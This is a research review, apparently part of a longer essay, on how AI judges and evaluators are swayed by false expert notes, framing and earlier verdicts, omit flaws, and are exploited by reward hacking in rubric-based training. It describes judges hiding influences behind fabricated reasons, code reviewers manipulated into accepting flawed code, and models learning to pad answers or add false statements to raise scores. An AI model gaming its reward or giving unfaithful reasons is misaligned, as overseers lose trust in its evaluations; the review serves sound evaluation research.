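When experimenters write a suspicion into an AI judge's input, they know whether it is true and can vary its wording or source, but the judge did not form the suspicion on its own.

### A note from an expert

In Brown and colleagues' experiment with false expert notes, the judge had to decide whether an AI agent had succeeded at a task, such as copying customer records into a database. The judge had a full record of the agent's steps and could run code, query databases and open files. The tasks came from five datasets, and automatic checks established which attempts had succeeded.

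Each of four models judged every attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority result as that model's verdict. The model then judged the attempt three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. If the model had passed the attempt, for example, the note said that a domain expert had "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. The note was therefore false whenever the model had been right, and the researchers counted each correct verdict it reversed as a harmful flip.

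| Judge | Harmful flips | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and narrowly the least accurate with it. The paper's figure of up to 40% matches the average for Opus 4.7 when all five datasets count equally. Results varied much more between individual pairs of judge and dataset. Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks (77%), while Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 10 of 393 on software bugs (3%). Sonnet 4.6 had also written the bug fixes in that dataset, so it may have kept its verdicts partly because the fixes resembled its own output.

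Even a half-hearted note had some effect. When the note began "I only skimmed this quickly" and suggested that the agent might not have finished, judges reversed 11% of their correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because a judge's answers vary from run to run. Brown and colleagues don't report how often the majority verdict changes when a judge repeats the task without a note. Such inconsistency could account for a good part of the 11% but matters little for the 31%.

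### Claims of failure and claims of success

A judge that believes a false claim of failure condemns sound work, as an evaluator does when it over-confirms a guess. A judge that believes a false claim of success misses a real failure. On four of the five datasets, judges were more likely to make the first mistake:

| Tasks | Harmful flips after a false claim of failure | Harmful flips after a false claim of success |
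|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Terminal commands | 28% | 5% |
| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

One likely reason is that a long task has many small details to object to, and one unmet requirement is enough to fail it. Brown and colleagues suggest that the exception arose because the agent had usually left passing tests behind. A judge may find it hard to dismiss a passing test and may readily use one as an excuse to overlook a fault.

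A hypothesis-first evaluator always starts from a claim of failure, which is the more persuasive kind on most of these tasks.

### Stating a flaw and asking about it

The most important result for designing such evaluators comes from a separate test of Sonnet 4.6. The judge examined failed attempts and marked each of seven or nine types of error as present or absent. The researchers then added a one-sentence note saying that the attempt contained every type of error on the list, and measured what share of the types first marked absent the judge now marked present. For example, if the judge marked two of seven types as present without the note and four with it, the note added two of the remaining five, or 40%.

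| What the note did | Share of remaining error types added |
|---|---|
| Stated that an expert had found the errors | 65% |
| Told the judge to treat the errors as found by an expert | 46% |
| Stated that an expert had flagged the errors and that they should be verified | 22% |
| Told the judge to verify the errors | 24% |

Stating that a flaw is present therefore had two to three times the effect of asking the judge to check for it. Whether the sentence was a statement or a command made less difference. This suggests that an evaluator should write its guesses as questions, such as "Is the splashdown date right?", rather than as conclusions, such as "The splashdown date is wrong". The branch-and-rethink prompt calls the first turn's suspicions "findings", which is closer to the riskier form.

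Doubtful wording also weakened the note's influence. When the note attributed the errors to an automated checker, the judge added 62% of the remaining error types if the note said they were "definitely" present, 41% if "likely" and 22% if "possibly". The "possibly" wording influenced the judge about as little as a request to verify.

Nobody had established which errors each attempt contained, so some of the added errors may have been real, and 65% isn't a false-alarm rate. Most of the added errors were probably not real, since few attempts would contain every type on the list. The request to verify also mentioned that an expert had flagged the errors, so a neutral question might have had an even smaller effect. Because the note named every type at once, the test can't show whether a judge told about one flaw overlooks the others.

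The researchers also tested the strongest version of the claim in different places. It added 77% of the remaining types when it appeared at the end of the judge's instructions, but 43% when it appeared as a single message inside the record of the agent's work. Repeating it in 25 messages throughout the record added 42%, so repetition did not strengthen the effect in this experiment.

### How the judges gave in

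Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types by comparing what each judge did with and without the note.

- **Over-trust.** The judge reached the right conclusion and then sided with the note. In the customer-records task, it confirmed that the agent had copied all 200 records correctly, wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the attempt.
- **Hallucination.** The judge invented a reason. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, one judge objected that the agent had worked in a backup folder, though the judge had already found that this was the folder it was supposed to assess.
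- **Under-investigation.** The judge stopped too early. An agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge counted the real employees and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, it never looked at the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

Over-trust, the main type for the two Claude judges, is mostly deference, but it also includes cases where the judge read the same evidence differently. In one case, an agent's answer named a Wikipedia page and gave it a footnote number but no link. Without the note, the judge decided that the footnote implied the link and passed the answer all three times. With the note, it counted the missing link as a failure all three times. This is confirmation bias in the strict sense, because the expectation changed how the judge interpreted an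 ambiguous fact.

The percentages for each type are approximate because three language models classified the flips. Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips and attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination, meaning invented evidence. The models agreed with the people's majority on 74% of the cases, but they chose hallucination far too often, 26 times compared with the people's 9.

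When given a false note, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B reversed fewer correct verdicts if they took more steps to investigate (correlations of −0.27 and −0.12). The two Claude judges reversed more (+0.21 and +0.23). Brown and colleagues conclude that prompting these judges to look harder won't fix the problem, but the correlations can't establish this. The judges chose how long to investigate, and they may have spent longer on ambiguous cases, where a note is most persuasive. An experimenter would have to set the number of steps to find out whether the extra steps do any harm.

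### Protecting a judge from false suspicions

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The simplest was a one-line "guard instruction", which warned that any earlier review might be unreliable and told the judge to reach its own conclusion. The second made the judge list the task's requirements and cite evidence for each. The third was a page of advice on careful judging, which the researchers derived from the judge's past mistakes. The last was a second pass that overturned any "fail" verdict that didn't cite a specific failure.

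A helpful flip is the reverse of a harmful one: the judge was wrong without the note and right with it.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Advice from past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass over "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The guard instruction removed most of the harm but also more than half of the benefit. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was correct whenever the judge had been wrong. The benefit was lost because the judge now ignored some of these correct suspicions.

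The guard may still have made the judge better at telling true notes from false ones. A judge that followed notes blindly would accept both equally often. Sonnet 4.6 accepted true notes 1.7 times as often as false ones without the guard (30% against 18%) and 2.4 times as often with it (12% against 5%). These ratios are a rough measure, because a judge is probably less sure of its wrong verdicts and so more easily persuaded to change them. Brown and colleagues also wrote the guard knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so the guard would probably work less well against an unfamiliar kind.

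The second pass had little effect, perhaps because a judge that agrees with the note can usually cite something. Unlike the meta-verifier for proofs, it checked whether the verdict cited a failure and had no tools to check whether the failure was real.

Brown and colleagues' models attributed about a third of the helpful flips to better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed that the director Ari Aster had chosen the film *Fanny and Alexander* for a published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from reading the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the answer. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film wasn't on it and failed the answer. A suspicion can evidently prompt a check the judge would otherwise skip, which is the main reason for guessing flaws. In another 29% of the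 helpful flips, the judge trusted the note too much but the note happened to be right, and in the remaining 38% it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

A judge's accuracy depends on how often the suspicions it is given are true and how well it tells true ones from false ones. When notes contradicted every verdict, Sonnet 4.6 switched 78 verdicts from right to wrong and 81 from wrong to right, so its accuracy hardly changed. Opus 4.7 switched 287 from right to wrong and 150 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell.

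### Code described as safe or faulty

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested both suspicion and reassurance on 250 pairs of code files. Each pair had one version with a known security flaw and another in which programmers had fixed it. Models reviewed the files under five descriptions, one neutral and the others suggesting weakly or strongly that the code was free of bugs or contained one. The figures below come from the paper's first version, which covers four older and mostly small models and calls the effect confirmation bias. A later version covers six models and calls it framing, which fits better because the model is given the belief instead of forming it.

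| Model | Flagged flawed code, neutral | Flagged flawed code, "bug-free" | Found the real flaw, neutral | Found the real flaw, "bug-free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

Telling models emphatically that the code was bug-free lowered the share of flawed files they flagged by 16 to 94 percentage points. These figures, which the researchers emphasize, overstate the loss for DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the warnings those models dropped were mostly false. When the researchers compared the warnings with the actual fixes, they found that most warnings under the neutral description were about something other than the real flaw. DeepSeek V3 flagged 106 fewer files under the bug-free description but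 found only about nine fewer real flaws. GPT-4o-mini lost nearly all its warnings, including correct ones, and went from finding about 77 real flaws to finding 8.

The opposite description seems at first to have had little effect. Strongly suggesting a bug raised the share of fixed files that models wrongly flagged by only 0.8 to 13.6 points, and Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that reassurance is far more powerful than suspicion. But the models already flagged 68% to 97% of the fixed files under the neutral description, which left little room for an increase. GPT-4o-mini had correctly passed only 8 of 250. A fairer measure is how many of the correct passes the suspicion removed:

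| Model | Fixed files correctly passed, neutral | Fixed files correctly passed, "contains a bug" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79 | 45 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 6 | 25% |

By this measure, the suspicion was quite harmful, though only Claude 3.5 Haiku passed enough files to give a reliable estimate. The weaker suggestion of a bug instead lowered that model's false alarms from 68% to 43%. A mild suspicion may have made it look more carefully, but one model's result is weak evidence for that.

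A description that strongly suggested a bug also helped each model find between 16 and 39 real flaws that it had missed under the neutral description. These counts do not account for any flaws that a model found under the neutral description but missed under the suggestive one.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) also found that positive descriptions of code make models less likely to detect security flaws. Stressing the benefit of approving code quickly made models miss more flaws, but stressing the damage a missed flaw could do barely changed their verdicts. According to the paper, a model looking for security flaws is already considering the danger, so a warning adds little. If so, a general suspicion that "something is wrong" may be nearly useless to an evaluator whose task is to find faults, and a guess would have to be specific to help.

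A second study by Alexopoulos and colleagues found that people trying to get flawed code accepted could exploit this weakness in commercial AI reviewers. Removing the description of the change let one reviewer catch 11 of the 16 flaws it had missed. When it was also told to ignore any remaining notes, it caught four of the other five. Developers can't always remove a description, because a reviewer often needs it to know what the code is supposed to do. Human reviewers are susceptible too. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), starting from an automated review strongly influenced 29 professional developers.

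### Earlier verdicts from another model

Many systems pass one model's verdict to the next, so testing this is closer to ordinary practice than testing the influence of a false expert. Kapetanovic and colleagues, whose random scores lowered judges' grades, also ran this test on messages from a company's marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited, and an older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it judged the messages on its own, but only 11.3% when it also saw the older model's label.

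GPT-4.1 was then shown wrong labels for 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10%) of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label. That is well below the 38% for Opus 4.7 with the expert's note, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier evaluations helped, and it then adopted the wrong label in 7 of 163 cases (4%). Telling it to reason step by step did not clearly help, as it still adopted the wrong label in 20 of 149 cases (13%). A warning that works for labels may not work for scores, though. In another test, GPT-4.1 graded a single summary from 0 to 5, and neither instruction reduced the effect of an earlier low score. That score lowered the grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

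### Reasons that hide the influence

The Claude judge's written reasons showed that it had deferred to the expert, so anyone reading them could have caught the mistake. Judges' reasons often leave out such influences. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers or stories, with false labels for who had written them or when. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Neither model's written reasons ever mentioned a label, citing clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

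An evaluator's explanation may not reveal when a guess has swayed its verdict. The judges in this experiment gave only a brief reason, though, and a longer one might have revealed the guess's influence.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for rationalization more directly. Five small open models compared two summaries, one labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older method. The two were usually paraphrases of each other written by the same model. When the labels changed, the explanations changed a great deal, even if the verdict stayed the same. But any change to a prompt can make a model reword its answer, so a better sign of rationalization is whether the new wording fits the label. The evidence for that is weak. An automatic measure found a fit in about 43% of explanations for the most affected model and in no more than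 10% for three of the others.

The researchers' remedy is to have the judge first write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then give scores using only those notes, and only then pick a winner. They tested it by showing the models false labels, getting a verdict and then revealing the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the reveal. Asking them to consider four criteria made almost no difference, but this method lowered the range to 5% to 22%.

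Part of this improvement came from ties. The two summaries said the same thing. When they had no labels, the ordinary prompt almost never produced a tie, while the evidence-first method produced one 82% to 94% of the time. A judge that has correctly called a tie has less reason to change its verdict when the labels change. The method might do less for a judge that has to pass or fail a single answer. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, making the judge cite evidence for each requirement lowered harmful flips only from 18% to 16%.

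### An expert's suspicion and the judge's own

A judge with no reason to doubt an expert's opinion should give it some weight as evidence. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that an attempt succeeded, and experts are right 95% of the time. An expert's note that it failed then has a likelihood ratio of 19 (0.95/0.05), which lowers the probability of success from 90% to 32%. Marking the attempt as a failure would be reasonable, even though the researchers would count it as a harmful flip. In the customer-records case, the judge had been 99% sure without the note. With the same expert accuracy, the note should have lowered that only to 84%, so the judge gave the expert too much weight.

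It would be partly reasonable for an AI judge to shift its assessment after reading an expert's note, because the note may be evidence of a flaw. The same shift would be entirely unreasonable after the judge's own guess, which adds no evidence to the text that prompted it.

The shift would probably be smaller for a suspicion the judge formed itself, though. When Brown and colleagues varied the source of the claim in the error-marking test, Sonnet 4.6 added 80% of the remaining error types when the note cited a domain expert, 62% when it named no source and 38% when it cited an earlier AI judge. The 38% is the closest available estimate for a judge's own guess, but an earlier AI judge is still a different judge, and the wording of that note also differed slightly. Models that gave higher grades to work labelled as their own might give more weight to their own suspicions than to another model's.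 In Koehler's experiments, however, people were less confident in hypotheses they had produced themselves.

Deference was the most common failure in Brown and colleagues' experiment, but a judge working from its own guess has nobody to defer to. It can still stop at the first supporting sign, invent support or interpret an ambiguous detail as a fault. Its own guesses may be more likely to cause these errors than the experimenters' notes were. The note about unmet requirements was the same for every attempt and was often irrelevant to the work being judged. A judge's own guess starts from something in the answer that looked wrong, so even when the guess is false, the judge will usually find something that seems to support it.

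## Flaws that AI evaluators leave out when told what to look for

A judge that follows up on one suspicion may also fail to mention other flaws. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving a model a narrow task or a fixed list of criteria and checking what it leaves out.

### A second finding next to the nodule

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models 64 short written radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that can stop the heart). Each model got every case under three instructions. The focused instruction called for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the strict one told the model to report only the nodule, and the open one called for all clinically significant findings.

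The inattentional gap is how much less often a model reports the second finding under a narrower instruction than under the open one. Shin counts only cases where the same model reported the finding under the open instruction, so a model that can't recognize a collapsed lung doesn't count as leaving one out. For example, if a model reports the finding in 60 cases under the open instruction and in 15 of those under the focused one, the gap is 75 percentage points.

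Shin also adapted the gorilla experiments by pasting a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asking the models to count the pairs of ribs.

| Model | Reported the second finding during a nodule work-up | Reported the star while counting ribs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

Under the open instruction, the models reported the second finding in nearly every case and the star in 79% to 96% of images. Under the strict instruction, no model ever reported the second finding.

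When Shin asked GPT-4o to describe everything in images with nothing pasted in, it falsely reported an artificial object 36% of the time. No model did this when asked to count ribs.

Shin then tried 24 of the cases on the flagship models of three companies. Under the narrower instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 still reported the second finding in 83% to 96% of cases. It reported it in 96% even when the prompt forbade mentioning anything other than what it was told to look for and warned that doing so would count as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5 never reported it, but many of its responses were empty, leaving only nine cases for the focused comparison.

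The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful. The two models with the largest gaps in the table date from 2024. Shin worked alone, built the cases from templates and used language models to score the responses. The scoring models read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so later warnings didn't count. When Shin repeated the focused test and had the scoring models read full responses, the rates for the two OpenAI models rose to about 20%, still a very large drop from nearly 100%.

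### Failing to notice and failing to mention

Shin argues that the instruction causes the models' blindness, just as it does in people who miss the gorilla while following an instruction. The objection that the models were only following instructions is therefore, in Shin's view, not a rival explanation.

That is fair about the cause, but viewers who miss the gorilla don't know it was there, while a model may detect the collapsed lung and leave it out because nobody asked about it. Shin measured only what the models reported, so his results can't show whether they failed to detect the lung or just didn't mention it. The difference matters for an evaluator because asking about a flaw should be enough to bring it out if the evaluator detected it. If it didn't, the work needs to be read again, perhaps by a different reader.

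Another of Shin's tests suggests that response length matters. When the prompt contained one question about the nodule, responses averaged 189 characters and almost never included the second finding. With three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the second finding in 88% of cases, although the OpenAI models still never did. A judge that is only allowed to say whether a guessed flaw is real could therefore leave out more flaws than a judge that writes a full critique.

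A hypothesis-first evaluator usually has a broader task than these models had. It has to decide how good an answer is, and it can mention things it didn't guess. The experiment is closest to a system that sends each guess to a judge in a separate prompt.

### Asking whether anything else is wrong

Shin also tested a remedy, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a critic. It read 24 cases along with GPT-4o-mini's reports on the nodules and flagged any critical finding the reports had omitted. The reports mentioned none of the second findings, and the critic caught all 24. On 24 similar cases without a second finding, the critic raised three false alerts. In one it disputed the advice about the nodule, and in the other two it flagged a missing reassuring statement. None of the alerts reported a nonexistent acute condition.

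This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add an open-ended pass to an evaluator, but the test was easy. Models found nearly all of these conditions when asked an open question, so the critic only had to read a short description and name the other problem in it.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that AI judges were much worse at detecting a missing fact than an added or altered one. The judges compared a doctor's notes with a transcript of the consultation. The researchers had removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They tested eight versions of a judge and measured how often each scored a flawed note below an intact copy, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 50%. The rates were 79% to 94% when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one was missing.

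Four of the eight prompts explicitly asked whether anything important was missing, but this helped very little. A judge given one of these prompts flagged 42% of the notes that had an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues think the question helps so little because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help. A system that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, while the best of the original scoring judges caught 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%. The single prompt also had more room to reason than the original judges, which may explain part of its lead. Both fact-listing methods still missed most omissions.

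Suppose the Apollo answer had left out the return date. A judge could catch this by listing what the user asked for (the landing date and the return date) and checking the answer for each. Because the list comes from the request, the judge can find a flaw it never suspected.

### Rubrics as guesses fixed in advance

A rubric reflects what its author expected to matter. If it omits a requirement, a judge can assess every written criterion correctly and still miss a violation of that requirement, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out for software.

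Some requirements are hard to foresee. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes an earlier finding that people change their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the outputs they have seen. This is one reason to use evaluators such as branch-and-rethink, which choose criteria after reading the responses. Brainstorming more criteria beforehand may not be enough. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) traces the weakness of model-written rubrics to ranking the candidate criteria rather than generating them, so a model may come up with the right criterion but rank it too low to include in the rubric.

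No known study counts the flaws that an evaluator finds outside its own guesses. The closest, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), counts flaws outside a rubric. Its judge graded reports on the security of 12 invented cloud-computing systems and had a full inventory of each system to check them against. A report had to satisfy every criterion to pass. For each system, the researchers added a real weakness that the rubric's author had never seen and included a report that did not mention it.

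| Rubric | Correct reports passed | Unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 35 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| The same, after a model revised it for four rounds | 2 of 36 | 11 of 12 |
| Written by a model, then corrected using 36 labelled reports | 30 of 36 | 12 of 12 |
| The same, after a model revised it for four rounds | 29 of 36 | 1 of 12 |

The hand-written rubric caught every flaw its author had planned for but no others. The 11 catches in the second row mean little, because that rubric gave a failing grade to nearly every report, good or bad.

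The third rubric succeeded because it included an open check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. This check apparently caused no false alarms, since the criteria that came from the labelled reports caused none of the six wrong rejections.

Models that reviewed this rubric to improve it tended to remove the open check. Claude Opus 5.5 deleted it for nearly every system, in one case calling it vague. Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced it with a list of the weaknesses it expected, and the share of unforeseen omissions caught fell from 100% to 25%.

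Taking the rubric away didn't help. Judges that gave a verdict without any criteria passed 75% to 100% of the reports that omitted one of the originally planned findings, so removing a judge's guesses doesn't ensure that it checks for everything.

Asgari and colleagues' judge didn't form the guesses itself. It also had an inventory to compare each report with, whereas most answers don't come with a complete list of what they should contain. Four of the 12 omissions were also among the labelled reports, so the model that wrote the open check had seen examples of what it needed to catch.

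### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A gap in a rubric does more damage when developers train a model on the scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, using a separate rubric for each question. A strong judge supplied the reward, and it agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 92% of criteria.

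The panel of three models then preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were lopsided. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and the researchers trained one model per setting. The panel may also be wrong when it judges without a rubric, for example by undervaluing a medical detail that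 the rubric rightly required.

Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten topics an answer covers and doesn't score accuracy. An answer that covers five topics without a mistake scores 5, while one that covers eight topics but makes two false statements scores 8. If someone uses the rubric once, the worst result is one bad choice. But training a model on these scores makes it more likely to write answers like the second one, so its next batch contains more false statements, which again lose no points.

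False statements spread in this example because they come with the extra topics that the rubric rewards, even though it doesn't reward the false statements themselves. A flaw that nobody checks for can spread this way whenever it makes a high score easier to get.

How consistently the evaluator misses a flaw also matters. A flaw that it guesses in only 30% of its readings still lowers the model's average reward, so training discourages that flaw, but not one the evaluator never guesses. An evaluator whose guesses vary between readings should therefore be safer to train against than one that always guesses the same three flaws, even if both have the same average coverage.

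### Widening or varying the criteria

Two research teams have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit, one by finding what the rubrics leave out and the other by varying which criteria count.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training starts:

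1. One model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but contains a flaw.
2. A separate judge checks that the flaw is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the change.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds. The finished rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one pass and 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained with the finished rubrics scored highest on 13 of 15 measures, sometimes by a small margin. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

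In the version most useful for understanding hypothesis-first evaluators, the first model only described possible flaws, without writing an answer that contained them. Accuracy was 71.7%, not much better than with no revision. On a set of difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, and the researchers suggest that criteria based on unverified flaws had penalized valid answers. A guess about what a rubric has missed can evidently be wrong too, and adding it to the rubric untested can create false alarms.

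RubricArmor improves coverage, but only for flaws the attacking model can generate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that the judge's mistakes in the second step can end up in the rubric.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but omits a random 30% to 50% of its criteria from scoring at each training step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on steps where that criterion is omitted.

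The researchers tracked quality with a stronger judge on separate questions. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on science questions peaked at 67.5% and had fallen by 21.5 points after 600 steps. With dropout, which ignored about half the criteria at each step, it fell by 16.4 points. Over the last 200 steps, the average science score was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% with the full rubric. In medicine, the averages were 30.1% and 28.2%. Ignoring 60% of the criteria made the medical score slightly worse than using them all.

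Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and each comparison is based on a single training run. Dropout also can't help with flaws that no criterion covers, because it doesn't add criteria.

Grouping similar criteria and ignoring them together worked even better. If two nearly identical criteria each have a 50% chance of being ignored independently, both are ignored only 25% of the time, so the same trick usually still works.

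### Missed flaws and false alarms in training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared the damage from the two kinds of error in a setting where the true quality of every answer could be calculated. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. The policies were small programs, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts each decision depended on.

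They trained the model with several faulty verifiers (programs or models that supply the reward). They call a verifier optimistic if it overrates explanations on average and pessimistic if it underrates them. An evaluator that misses flaws is optimistic in this sense, and one that accepts imaginary flaws is pessimistic.

One optimistic verifier checked whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant facts. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. In one run, the score the verifier gave ended at 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact verifier, the true score rose to 0.87 on average.

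Across the faulty verifiers, the damage roughly followed a simple formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is how much lower the true score ends up than it would after training with the exact verifier. It is roughly β × s × u, where s is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations and u is the share of training steps in which the explanations get different scores. The model learns nothing from the other steps. The multiplier β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. If s is 20% and u is 60%, an optimistic verifier lowers the true score by about 0.22 points and a pessimistic one by about 0.09.

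Optimistic errors were therefore about 2.3 times as harmful as pessimistic ones. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to an optimistic verifier rewarding a bad habit the model can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples. When the researchers repeated the work with different software, optimistic errors were again worse, but the ratio was very uncertain (3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5) and the overall damage was much smaller. All the models were small, and the formula comes from a single kind of task.

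Verifiers that underrated explanations sometimes did harm. One misread whether each fact was present 15% of the time, and it left the true score at about 0.66, lower than where it started. Another used an outdated copy of the policy and underrated explanations by even more, but it did no clear damage because it still ranked them in nearly the right order.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues, whom Arunkumar and colleagues cite, seem to have found the opposite. They added random errors to the grading of school mathematics problems, and marking right answers wrong did more harm than marking wrong answers right. The randomness may explain the difference, because a model can't learn to exploit an oversight that happens by chance.

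A hypothesis-first evaluator that keeps guessing the same few flaws will keep missing the others, so its oversights become more like those of the optimistic verifiers. Its false alarms could be just as consistent. If it always suspects that dates are wrong and confirms the suspicion too easily, a model trained against it might learn to leave dates out. Over-confirmation would then do more harm than these experiments suggest.
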